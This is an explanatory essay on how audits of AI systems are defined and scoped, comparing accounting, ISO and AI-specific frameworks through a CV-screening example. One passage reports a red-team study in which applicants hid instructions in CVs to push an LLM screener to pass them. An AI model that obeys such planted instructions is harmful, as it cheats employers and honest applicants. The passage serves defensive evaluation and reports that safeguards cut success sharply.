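# Auditing AI systems: the concepts an audit needs, and how scope, criteria and evidence are set

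## What an audit is, and what is unsettled when the object is AI

An audit is an independent examination of something against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. In the most familiar kind, an outside accountant compares a company's financial statements with accounting rules and gives shareholders an opinion on them. Safety auditors do comparable work in factories, food plants and airlines. Over the past decade or so, researchers, regulators and consulting firms have also applied the word to examinations of AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) warned that without a shared understanding of the term, it is hard to verify a claim that an AI system has been audited.

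### The five elements of an audit

Accountants have worked out the parts of an audit in the most detail. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for their profession, lists five elements in its framework: parties, subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report (*Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance*, 2022). The framework covers "assurance" in general, meaning the justified confidence that users get from an independent practitioner's conclusion. An audit of accounts is one service that provides assurance.

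An audit has three parties: an auditor who examines something, a responsible party who answers for it, and intended users who read the report and act on it. The responsible party may be one of the users but never the only one. A firm that wants a check only for itself can still use the method, provided the report restricts its use to that firm.

The subject matter is whatever the auditor examines. The IAASB's examples include a company's cash flows, its greenhouse gas emissions and its compliance with a law, so the scheme does not exclude AI. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject matter, such as accounting rules for cash flows or a measurement protocol for emissions. The auditor gathers sufficient appropriate evidence, meaning enough relevant and reliable evidence to support a conclusion, and then states that conclusion in a written report.

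Suppose an employer screens CVs with software licensed from a vendor. The vendor pays another company for access to a general-purpose language model and adds its own instructions, scoring scale and recruiter interface. A board member who has read about discrimination claims asks for "an audit". This request leaves every element of the audit open. Any of the three companies might be the responsible party. The subject matter might be the model, the tool or the employer's whole shortlisting process, and the board member has named no criteria.

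### Established criteria or articulated expectations

Accounting students learn a definition of auditing that a committee of the American Accounting Association published in *A statement of basic auditing concepts* (1973). It defines an audit as a "systematic process of objectively obtaining and evaluating evidence" about assertions, to establish "the degree of correspondence between those assertions and established criteria" and communicate the result to interested users. A textbook chapter, MyEducator's *1.5 Audit Defined*, explains that assertions are claims management makes openly or by implication. For example, a company that records $15 million owed by customers implies that the sales were genuine and that the customers will probably pay.

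Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, needed a definition broad enough to cover the 341 academic studies they had collected, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They define an audit as an independent assessment of "an identified audit target" through "an evaluation of articulated expectations", with "the implicit or explicit objective of accountability".

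The newer definition adds accountability, meaning that the assessment has to play some part in a judgement with consequences for the technology, so the team excluded papers that measured fairness or safety in the abstract. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that an auditor must therefore be able to explain why the assessment is happening and what it should achieve, as well as how it works. Under the 1973 wording, the auditor's job ends once the users have the results, and the users decide what to do next.

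Birhane and colleagues drop the requirement for established criteria and explicitly leave the type of criteria out of their definition. The expectations may be as loose as a list of AI principles or as tight as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a hiring procedure when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. The definition also drops management's assertions, so an auditor may test for something that nobody promised.

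This looseness is useful because it lets an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica count as an audit. The investigation examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts it among the audits that prompted calls for more. But the looseness is a problem for anyone who must rely on a conclusion without redoing the work. Two auditors with different expectations can examine the same CV-screening tool and reach opposite verdicts, each correct by that auditor's expectations, so the board member would learn little from either.

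The accounting wording therefore looks like the better base, although read literally it covers only economic actions and events. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has already removed that restriction. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. ISO accepts a company's own policies as criteria, but the criteria must exist before the audit. According to a note to the definition of "audit" in *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, the requirements come first so that the auditor can collect the relevant information.

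Some writers on AI follow this approach. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a "criterion audit" in which the auditor first learns how the algorithm works and in what context. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more documents or interviews where needed, and forms an initial opinion. The auditor then verifies the evidence, reaches a final opinion and publishes a report.

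### Three traditions behind one word

The disagreement over definitions has a history. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. Mökander recounts that in the 1980s auditors moved from checking past transactions towards assessing whether a company's processes kept its risks down. IT auditing developed alongside financial auditing, because accountants who rely on figures from a computer have to know who can alter the software and the data. Citing the sociologist Michael Power, Mökander observes that financial auditors can look into fraud but mainly produce comfort, meaning trust between parties whose interests differ.

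Product and safety certification grew out of industrial accidents and is strictest in aerospace. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe audits of how aircraft components work together, a practice that dates from the 1960s. External auditors follow a standard and test at the level each requirement applies to, so they test the whole system for faults that arise in the whole system.

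Social scientists use "audit study" in another sense, to mean a field experiment in which they vary one characteristic of a person and observe how others respond. They have run such experiments since the 1950s. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs that were similar except for the name, and found that CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. Researchers later applied the method to software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

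These experimenters usually need no permission from the organisation they study, and many of them hope to provoke a reaction. Mökander sees a deep tension between provoking a reaction and producing comfort. This tension appears as soon as the employer looks for an auditor. Every candidate would call the result an audit, but an accounting firm would probably start with the controls around the tool, a certification body would ask which standard applies, and a social scientist would send in pairs of CVs.

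### Evaluations, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

Several other activities produce documents that people mistake for audits. The most common is the evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a good evaluation in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They took real job advertisements and used language models to write a CV with exactly the required qualifications for each. They then added preferred qualifications or removed required ones to make pairs in which one candidate was better by construction, and asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the better candidate. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger performers, did so 96% of the time.

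The experiment cannot show whether 96% is good enough for the employer, because nobody had set a threshold for this employer's jobs, and the researchers call a high score necessary but not sufficient. An auditor could use their test as evidence, but the audit would still need criteria, a responsible party and a conclusion for somebody to rely on.

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find out how it fails. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) includes such an exercise in a larger study of CV screening. It tested whether staff without the authority to change a decision, or applicants who hid instructions in their CVs, could get a candidate through. Without safeguards, the hidden instructions succeeded in up to about 96% of attempts; with clear permission rules and a marked boundary around the CV text, the figure fell below 6%. A successful attack proves that a weakness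 exists, but a run of failed attacks proves much less, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Roy and colleagues call their whole study an audit. It fits Birhane and colleagues' definition if one accepts that it aims at accountability, but it does not fit the IAASB's.

An impact assessment covers the likely effects of a planned activity, and the organisation planning the activity usually writes it. EU data protection law may require the employer, before it switches the tool on, to describe the planned processing, the risks to applicants and the measures it will take to address those risks. An auditor might later check whether the employer completed this assessment and followed it.

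A certificate is a statement that can follow an audit. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum, which closed at the start of 2026, describes certification as attestation by a third party and lists the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 among its examples. The vendor may well hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but that certificate concerns how the vendor manages information security and is no evidence that the tool ranks applicants sensibly. After the audit, the issuing body repeats its checks to keep the certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw it.

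Writers on AI use the word "audit" more loosely than accountants do. The IAASB tells practitioners who do consulting work, or who only carry out procedures agreed with the client, to avoid using the word inappropriately in their reports. Davis and colleagues searched for AI audits that looked beyond the model to the surrounding system and found 58 relevant documents, about two thirds of which proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

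### Where AI strains the elements

Better vocabulary would clear up part of the confusion. The rest comes from the technology and the way companies sell it.

One difficulty is that a single test of an AI system is weak evidence. A ledger adds up to the same total every time, but a language model typically chooses its words partly at random, so the same CV may score differently on two runs. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the models that were best at ranking candidates still reversed a large fraction of their decisions when the experimenters reworded a CV without changing the applicant's competence. The study tested openly downloadable models, not commercial screening products. Roy and colleagues found that when a model compares two CVs, their order affects which one it picks. The auditor therefore has to estimate how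 often the tool errs, and somebody has to decide how much inconsistency is tolerable.

An AI tool can also change after it is audited, whereas financial statements describe a year that is over. The vendor can rewrite the tool's instructions the day after the auditor leaves, and the model's developer can replace the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

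The number of companies involved also complicates an audit. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. The employer's vendor could end up in the same position. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on. That seems too strong for some purposes, since an auditor can count the applicants the tool shortlisted last year without knowing how the developer trained the model. The argument is stronger for claims about how the tool will treat future applicants.

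Criteria may be the hardest part of an AI audit to set. Laws and policies call for systems that are accurate, fair or robust, but Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI. CV screening shows why the gap persists. Measuring accuracy requires knowing who the best candidate was, and Castleman and colleagues point out that the usual substitute, a human recruiter's choice, carries the recruiter's own mistakes and biases.

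Following a published standard does not necessarily make testing adequate. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five reports in which US forensic laboratories tested software that interprets DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the national standard for such tests. The standard's developers had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever testing exposed failures, but none of the reports did so. The standard left key concepts undefined and required laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they could do with little or no testing. Laboratories still cite their compliance in court to persuade judges that the results are reliable.

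### Questions to settle before the work starts

The IAASB requires practitioners to check several preconditions before they accept an engagement. The parties' roles must be suitable, the criteria must be suitable and available to the users, and the practitioner must expect to be able to get the evidence. For the CV-screening tool, these preconditions translate roughly into the following questions.

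1. Whose rules will the auditor follow: the accounting profession's, ISO's or a set written for AI? (Whether any of them amounts to a coherent framework for AI is in dispute.)
2. Who will rely on the conclusion, what will they decide with it, and who is independent and competent enough to give it to them?
3. Does the audit cover the general-purpose model, the vendor's tool, the tool as this employer has configured it, or the whole hiring process, including the recruiters who read the scores?
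4. Which requirements apply, and what result would count as failing them?
5. Will all three companies open their systems, records and staff to the auditor, and did they keep the records that make an audit possible?
6. How many CVs and repeated runs are enough, and how large an error would change the users' decision?
7. What form will the conclusion take, who may read it, and which changes to the tool would end its validity?

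The board member probably has no answer to most of these, and the vendor may be unable to answer the fifth on behalf of the model's developer. Still, where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject matter, the IAASB allows an engagement on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear how little it covers. The employer could commission an audit of last year's shortlisting rates for men and women. It could also pay for an agreed list of tests and receive the factual findings without an overall conclusion, but then the report should not be called an audit.

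## Choosing a framework for the audit

The employer with the CV-screening tool can choose from several sets of rules for the auditor to follow. Accountants have an international standard for examining things other than accounts. Certification bodies use ISO standards to check how an organisation manages its AI, and researchers have written procedures specifically for AI systems. People in the field disagree about whether any of these amounts to a coherent framework. A more basic doubt is whether AI systems meet the assumptions that auditing rests on. One way to compare the options is by how much each specifies about the five elements of an audit: parties, subject matter, criteria, evidence and report.

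### The accountants' general standard

ISAE 3000 is the accounting profession's standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information, so a practitioner (the standard's word for the auditor) can apply it to an AI system. The IAASB's current version, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), adds two roles to the usual three of practitioner, responsible party and intended users. The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria to the subject matter, and the engaging party agrees the terms of the engagement with the practitioner. One organisation can hold several roles, but the only other role open to the practitioner is that of measurer or evaluator.

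In the CV-screening case, the employer's recruitment department might be responsible for the shortlisting. The vendor might calculate how often the tool shortlists men and women, and the board might hire the practitioner and read the report. This arrangement is clearer than the board member's original request because it separates the people who run the process from those who measure it and those who check the measurement.

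The type of engagement depends on who measures the subject matter. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures it, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement, meaning errors that could change the users' decisions. For example, the vendor produces a table of selection rates and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring, for example by running a set of CVs through the tool and reporting the selection rates. The engagement remains direct even if the vendor signs a statement afterwards.

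The IAASB wrote the standard's detailed requirements for attestation engagements. Practitioners may also use them for direct engagements, "adapted and supplemented as necessary". This is awkward for AI because if a vendor has never measured how its tool behaves, the auditor has nothing to check and would have to do the measuring. The standard offers the least instruction on this kind of work.

Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must establish that the subject matter is identifiable and can be measured consistently against suitable criteria. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to what users need to know and come from a law or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process. Criteria written for a single engagement get no such presumption, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If a precondition is missing and the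 client cannot fix it, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

The standard distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB offers rules of thumb for judging reliability, but cautions that each has important exceptions. Evidence is usually more reliable when it comes from outside the company rather than inside it, when the practitioner observes something directly rather than hearing about it from staff, and when it is a record made at the time rather than a later spoken account. By these rules, an auditor who watches the tool score a batch of CVs gets more reliable evidence than one who asks the vendor's engineers how well it scores them.

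### Is only the content missing?

Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that people working on AI keep trying to rediscover what accountants settled long ago, such as how to keep an auditor independent and what makes a report credible. In his view, the assurance standard ISAE 3000 already supplies this structure, but the field lacks criteria for judging AI systems and technical methods for applying them.

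Brown argues that an audit links a claim, some evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. He therefore thinks the usual objection, that AI systems are more complex and changeable than balance sheets, is true but misses the point. His main example is the audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, for which the European Commission used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark. By his account, the framework was ready and the auditors could handle questions about the platforms' procedures, but they had hardly any criteria for how the algorithms behaved.

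He concedes three gaps:

- **Criteria.** Suitable measures of bias vary with the use, the community and the law, and nobody has yet standardised safety criteria for systems that generate text or images.
- **Variable behaviour.** Accountants developed ideas such as sufficient evidence and material misstatement for things that mostly hold still. There is no settled answer to how many outputs make an adequate sample, or to how an auditor should treat variation between demographic groups when that variation is itself the subject of the audit.
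- **Competence.** The firms best able to test AI systems often lack deep training in assurance, and firms with that training often cannot test the systems.

The accountants' rules already partly address the shortage of competence by letting a practitioner rely on an outside expert. The practitioner must first assess the expert's competence and objectivity, must understand enough of the field to judge the work, and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. An accounting firm could therefore hire machine-learning specialists to test the CV-screening tool, but it could not shift responsibility to them if the tests were badly designed. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on external experts, with effect for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

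Brown is the founder and chief executive of BABL AI, which audits AI systems under ISAE 3000 and was among those that urged the Commission to build on the standard. His firm stands to gain if regulators agree with him. That is a reason to examine his evidence closely, but hardly a reason to dismiss his argument, which anyone can check against the standard's text.

Checked that way, the argument seems about half right. The standard defines the roles, the conditions for taking on the work and the form of the conclusion in more detail than most writing on AI audits does. But the gaps that Brown concedes affect the criteria, the evidence and the auditor's ability to judge either. Under the standard's own rules, an auditor who cannot find suitable criteria for the claim that a tool picks the best candidates should decline to give assurance on it. Declining is the correct result under a coherent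 framework, but it leaves the board without an answer about the tool.

Brown fairly cites sustainability reporting as a field that extended existing methods successfully, but its history also suggests that a general standard may not be enough by itself, even when almost all large firms use it. According to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*, 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent in 2021. The IAASB nevertheless wrote a separate standard, ISSA 5000, for assurance on sustainability information. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025).

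Not all legislators treat the structure as settled either. Brown reports that in April 2026 Virginia's General Assembly directed a commission to study whether a framework for organisations that independently verify AI is feasible. He thinks the commission's questions match the parts of ISAE 3000 almost one for one.

### Certifying the organisation

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. The best-developed form for AI at present assesses organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and records through which an organisation handles AI. A certification body audits the organisation against these requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them.

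A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets additional requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of management systems in general. The IEC (2025), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, classes this kind of certification as third-party conformity assessment. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, treats AI certification as a new market in which auditors need their own competence criteria. The standards cover organisations that provide, develop or use AI, so the model developer, the vendor and the employer could each apply for a certificate.

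This scheme does well on the five elements. The parties are clear, the criteria exist before the audit, there are rules for the auditors, and the outcome is a certificate. Its weakness is the subject matter, which is probably different from what the board member has in mind.

A certified vendor could still sell a faulty tool. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a bias assessment before each release. Staff carry one out using a few hundred English-language CVs from software engineers, record a low risk and have the responsible manager sign it. A certification auditor finds the policy, the assessment and the signature. But the employer uses the tool to hire nurses, and it gives lower scores to the many who trained abroad and describe their qualifications in unfamiliar terms. A good auditor might question the narrow sample, but the auditor's task is to judge the management system, which can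 meet its requirements even when one of the vendor's products performs badly. Brown likewise points out that an organisation with excellent documentation can deploy a biased hiring model, and that an audit of its management system will not catch the bias.

Certification still offers something a test doesn't, because a working management system makes it more likely that somebody will test the new version when the vendor replaces the one an auditor tested. But a practitioner who reports on a process under the accountants' rules ordinarily draws a conclusion only about the period of the engagement and gives no opinion on whether the process will continue to work.

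### Procedures written for AI

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020 by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out an early and much-cited procedure for auditing an AI system from start to finish. It is meant for a company's own staff to use before release. The auditors first set the scope by asking what the system is for and whom it might harm. Next they map and interview the people involved. They then collect documents, such as descriptions of the training data and the model, and test the system for failures. Finally, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and decide what to do about the remaining risks. The procedure draws on industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers list the ways a design could fail before anyone uses it.

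Internal auditors can see things that outsiders rarely can, and they can stop a release. But the company sets the expectations, does the checking and receives the report. The accountants' definition requires outside users, and an internal audit has none, so it is closer to careful self-assessment. Its lasting value for an external auditor may be the records a vendor creates by following the procedure, which the auditor can check later.

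*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit" for external auditors. The criteria must be standardised and public, the audit must measure compliance with a law or another set of requirements, the auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and the public must be able to see at least part of the results. First, the auditor learns about the system through a questionnaire or interviews. Second, the auditor reviews the company's documents against each criterion. Third, the auditor verifies those documents, which may mean reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a bias calculation. Fourth, a published report gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors before publication. Fifth, a certificate records whether the system passed or failed.

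The team tried the method on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law explicitly requires only an analysis of disparate impact, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The team wrote eight criteria for that analysis, then added three on governance and three on risk assessment. It added these because it doubted that a reader could trust the results without knowing who was responsible for them and what risks the company had considered.

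One of its examples closely fits the CV-screening tool. If recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, an auditor who counts every listed candidate as "selected" may find no difference between groups, even if one group usually appears on page three. The risk assessment should identify this problem, and the auditor who checks the ratios should then ask whether "selected" ought to mean "on the first page".

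A criterion auditor could test the system directly, but the team prefers that the company run the tests and the auditor check them. It argues that this is more efficient and protects independence, since people who run a test are poorly placed to judge its rigour. This preference is debatable because it conflicts with the IAASB's rule of thumb that direct observation is more reliable evidence, and the team accepts that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. If the vendor chooses the CVs for the tests, the auditor may confirm every calculation without learning how the tool treats the applicants the vendor left out.

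The criterion audit leaves other matters to institutions that barely exist. Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning, while AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent. Local Law 144 does not require a tool to pass its audit. The team warns that little stops auditors from winning clients by making their audits easy to pass. A competitor could base an audit on the same law, drop the criteria on governance and risk, and sell it for less under the same name.

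The criterion audit should also not count as independent support for the view that a framework exists, because everyone on the team, including Brown, worked for a business that had used the method commercially since 2022, and the team modelled it on financial auditing. Its two approaches to testing are loosely adapted from direct and attestation engagements. It is best understood as a version of the accountants' model with public criteria and a public result added. Those additions are valuable when the people affected, such as job applicants, are not the auditor's clients.

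### Do auditing's assumptions hold for AI?

All these frameworks take for granted that an audit of the thing in question is possible. Accounting scholars have tried to spell out what that involves. Almeida (2015), in *The Postulate Systems of Auditing in the Evolution of the American Thought*, recounts how Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf tried to give auditing a theory in 1961. They began with postulates, which are assumptions that a discipline needs as a starting point and may revise as it develops. In paraphrase, there were eight:

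1. Auditors can verify financial statements and data.
2. The auditor and the company's management have no necessary conflict of interest.
3. The information that management submits is free from collusion and other unusual irregularities.
4. Satisfactory internal controls remove the probability of irregularities.
5. A company that consistently applies accepted accounting principles presents its position fairly.
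6. Without clear evidence to the contrary, what was true of the company in the past will be true in the future.
7. When examining data to give an opinion, the auditor acts only as an auditor.
8. The auditor's professional status brings matching obligations.

Auditors can verify only some claims about AI. If an employer kept the records from its hiring tool, an auditor can calculate the rates at which men and women were shortlisted last year and compare them. But the auditor can't use those records to confirm that the tool found the best applicants, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

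The assumption about internal controls was optimistic even for financial accounts. Almeida observes that good controls make irregularities less likely but do not prevent all of them, and the same limit applies to the certified vendor with the narrow test sample. The assumption about accounting principles is even weaker for AI because of the shortage of criteria noted earlier. AI has no accepted principles that, applied consistently, would give a fair picture of how a system behaves.

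The assumption that the past predicts the future looks like the auditing postulate least suited to AI, because a vendor can replace the model overnight. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because auditing theorists had already moved away from the assumption. Tom Lee left it out when he revised the postulates in 1993, and Almeida links the omission to a business environment that had become unstable and hard to predict. Auditors can do without the assumption if they accept that their conclusions will become outdated.

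The postulates about conflicts of interest and the auditor's conduct depend more on how the market for audits works than on the technology. They are clearly harder to defend when a vendor pays for its own audit and can shop around for a lenient auditor.

David Flint's 1988 list is easier to apply to AI because he did not confine it to financial statements. According to *Philosophy of Auditing*, an anonymous online summary, Flint first required that one party be accountable to another. The matter must be too remote, complex or important for the accountable party to discharge that duty without an audit. The auditor must be independent, free to investigate and report, and able to verify the subject matter with evidence. People must be able to set standards and measure performance against them. The meaning of the audited statements must be clear enough for the auditor to explain how much credibility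 they deserve. Lastly, the audit must produce an economic or social benefit.

AI easily meets the complexity condition, since an applicant has no realistic way to examine a language model. The accountability condition is only partly met, because the employer answers to applicants under discrimination law, but an applicant usually has no dealings with the company that built the model. The auditor is not free to investigate if the vendor decides what the auditor may see. Flint's condition on standards is easier to meet than it first appears. It requires only that setting standards be possible, and the employer could already agree a tolerance for differences in selection rates.

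Clear meaning may be the condition that AI audits most often fail to meet. If a report calls the hiring tool fair, one board member may take this to mean that it shortlists men and women at equal rates, and another that it judges both equally accurately. With the right data, an auditor could verify either claim, but a report that doesn't define "fair" supports neither. The audit's social benefit depends on what the employer does with the report.

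These assumptions rule out particular claims, including some that vendors most like to make, but they don't make AI as a whole unauditable. An auditor using any of the frameworks has to check the assumptions separately for each claim.

### Power's objection

In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditing changes organizations to make them auditable. Auditors seldom find an organization ready to inspect. They cannot watch everything that happens in a hospital or a university, so they look for records, indicators and control systems. Managers produce these for the auditors and gradually start using them to manage. The auditors then check the control systems, while the underlying work may get little attention or may change to suit the indicators.

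Power's argument also applies to AI. A vendor that expects auditors to ask for the ratio between two groups' selection rates can adjust the shortlist until the ratio looks acceptable. It can also write an assessment, appoint a committee and keep detailed minutes. Everything the auditor examines will then be in order, but the tool may still prefer applicants who write in a certain style. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* borrows another of Power's ideas, the "regress of mistrust". If outsiders cannot see how auditors work, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and someone will soon want the auditor to be audited too.

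*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in the thesis. The original book concentrated on the United Kingdom. It tended to select cases where the effects had already appeared, which makes them look more general than they may be. It also lacked a theory of how the effects persist and change. A later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, proposes the audit trail as a mechanism. An audit trail is the chain of records that lets someone trace a reported figure back to its origin. Producing it creates accounts that others can audit, and also shapes the dispositions of the people who do the work. This helps explain why auditing keeps expanding despite its critics, but it does not establish how often the distortion outweighs the benefit.

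The best reply for AI is that software can be tested more directly than a hospital. An auditor with access to a CV-scoring tool can feed it CVs the vendor has never seen and check the output, without relying on the vendor's account of itself. Making a system auditable can also improve it. If the vendor starts to log which version scored each CV, a rejected applicant has a specific result to contest, and the vendor's engineers have a better chance of finding their own mistakes.

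The reply works only for audits that include such tests, so it does little to defend a certificate based on management procedures or a criterion audit in which the company does all the testing. Even direct tests lose value once vendors learn them and tune their tools to pass, so auditors would have to keep changing the CVs. Power's argument therefore doesn't settle whether a coherent framework exists, but it does show that a coherent framework can still lead auditors to examine the wrong thing.

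### Matching the framework to the purpose

| Framework | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | The roles of the parties, the conditions for accepting the work, general rules on evidence and the form of the conclusion | Criteria for how AI systems behave, how much evidence a variable system needs, and how to combine technical and assurance skills |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42006 | Criteria for the organisation's management system, requirements for certifiers and the certificate | Whether any particular AI system works acceptably |
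| The internal audit of Raji and colleagues | The order of work before release and the documents to collect | Independence, outside users, and criteria beyond the company's own principles |
| The criterion audit | Public criteria tied to a law or standard, the steps of the work and the contents of the public report | Criteria where the law is vague, the meaning of a pass, and who accredits and supervises auditors |

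The board's immediate worry is discrimination claims, and the strongest choice for that is probably an ISAE 3000 engagement on a narrow statement, such as one giving the tool's selection rates for men and women over the past year. The criterion audit's list can supply much of the content, including the definition of "selected". If the employer recruits in New York City, it could commission a criterion audit for Local Law 144 and publish the result.

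An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more useful earlier, when the employer is comparing vendors and wants to know which have a working process for handling updates and complaints, but the employer should not choose a vendor on the certificate alone. The procedure from Raji and colleagues suits the vendor's own team before each release, and the employer could ask to see the documents it produces.

None of the four frameworks can yet support an audit of whether the tool finds the best people for the job. If the board wants to know that, the employer would do better to pay for an evaluation, perhaps including interviews with a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected, and use the results to work out criteria for a later audit.

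## Settling who the audit is for and who may carry it out

Whichever framework the employer picks, someone has to match its roles to real companies and people. The CV-screening case involves the model developer, the vendor, the employer, the applicants and a regulator that enforces discrimination law. It makes sense to choose the intended user first, because that choice largely determines the other roles and the subject matter.

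| Intended user | Decision the user faces | Responsible party | What the auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's board | Whether to keep using the tool | The recruitment department | Selection rates for men and women over the past year |
| Other employers | Whether to license the tool | The vendor | How the tool ranks CVs for several kinds of job |
| Rejected applicants | Whether to complain or sue | The employer | Whether the tool and the recruiters applied the same rules to everyone |
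| The regulator | Whether to investigate | Whichever company owes the legal duty | Compliance with that duty |
| The vendor | Whether to keep building on this model | The model developer | How the model's behaviour changes between versions |

A report for one of these users may be useless to another. The board's figures for men and women would not help a nurse who trained abroad and wants to know why she ranked low. Applicants are the hardest users to serve, because they have no contract with the auditor and usually no right to see the report. If the employer wants them to rely on the audit, it has to arrange before the work starts for the report to be published.

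### First-, second- and third-party audits

People in the field classify auditors by their distance from the company under audit, but they disagree about the labels. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of AI assurance as a profession, calls an audit first-party when a company assesses itself, second-party when the auditor has a contract with the company, and third-party when there is no such contract. In ISO's usage, a second-party auditor is typically a customer checking a supplier, and a certification body counts as a third party even though the company seeking the certificate pays it. A vendor that advertises a "third-party audit" may therefore have chosen and paid its auditor, so a buyer learns more by asking who hired them.

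How much it matters who commissions an audit depends on what is being audited. An employer that hires a firm to test a vendor's tool wants to hear about faults before it renews the licence. If it hires the same firm to examine its own shortlisting of candidates, the employer is paying to have its own work judged.

Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's own audit when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing wrong, since the company gains little by inventing a fault. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audits too dependent on the company to give credible assurance on their own.

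An external auditor under contract can see the confidential records that the contract covers, and so can confirm a claim about how the vendor tests each release. A journalist or social scientist with no contract can show that the tool treats similar CVs differently, and has no client to please. But they rarely see enough to vouch for a tool when their tests find no problems.

Davis and colleagues found that over half of the documents they reviewed did not specify the auditor's role, and that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

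The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, says outside assessors may add confirmation of the developer's claims, "robust methodological independence" and extra expertise. Freedom to choose methods is valuable, but an assessor who has it can still depend on the developer for the next contract.

### Payment and other ties

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when actual emissions were typically higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

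The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while independent agencies rechecked a random selection of reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants cut their pollution.

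The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment rather than the rechecks. An inspector can also remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. Paying AI auditors from a central pool would probably achieve less until they have criteria precise enough for someone else to recheck their work.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still want to be hired again. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to independence. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers could hardly stay below such a limit, because there are so few of them. Auditors of CV-screening tools could meet it more easily, because those tools have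 many more vendors and users.

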